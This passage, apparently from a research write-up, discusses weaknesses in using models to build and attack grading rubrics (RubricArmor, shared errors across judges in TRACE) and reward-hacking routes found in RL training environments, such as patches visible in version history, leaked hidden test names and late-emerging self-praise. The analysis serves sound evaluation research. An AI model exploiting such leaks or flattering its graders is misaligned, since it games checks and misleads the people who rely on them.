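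The judge may miss the same errors as the attacker. RubricArmor uses one model to write the rubric, attack it, judge the attack and repair the rubric. If this model wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, the rubric won't require a warning, the attacker won't exploit the omission, and the quality judge will reject the objection if anyone points the omission out. Using models from several companies helps only if their mistakes differ. In TRACE, the three best models agreed on 90.9% of verdicts. Two models that were each right 65% of the time and made independent mistakes would agree only about 55% of the time, so these models probably shared many errors. Checks that run code or consult an expert are better protected against shared errors.

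Finally, a policy may be unable to use an exploit until it has learned something new. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training environments before the run but still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. Some environments exposed the correct patch in the project's version history, and another returned the names of hidden tests. An attack at an early checkpoint can also miss exploits that develop late, such as the self-praise in CHERRL. Repeating the attack with later checkpoints as the attacker would test what the policy has since learned to do.
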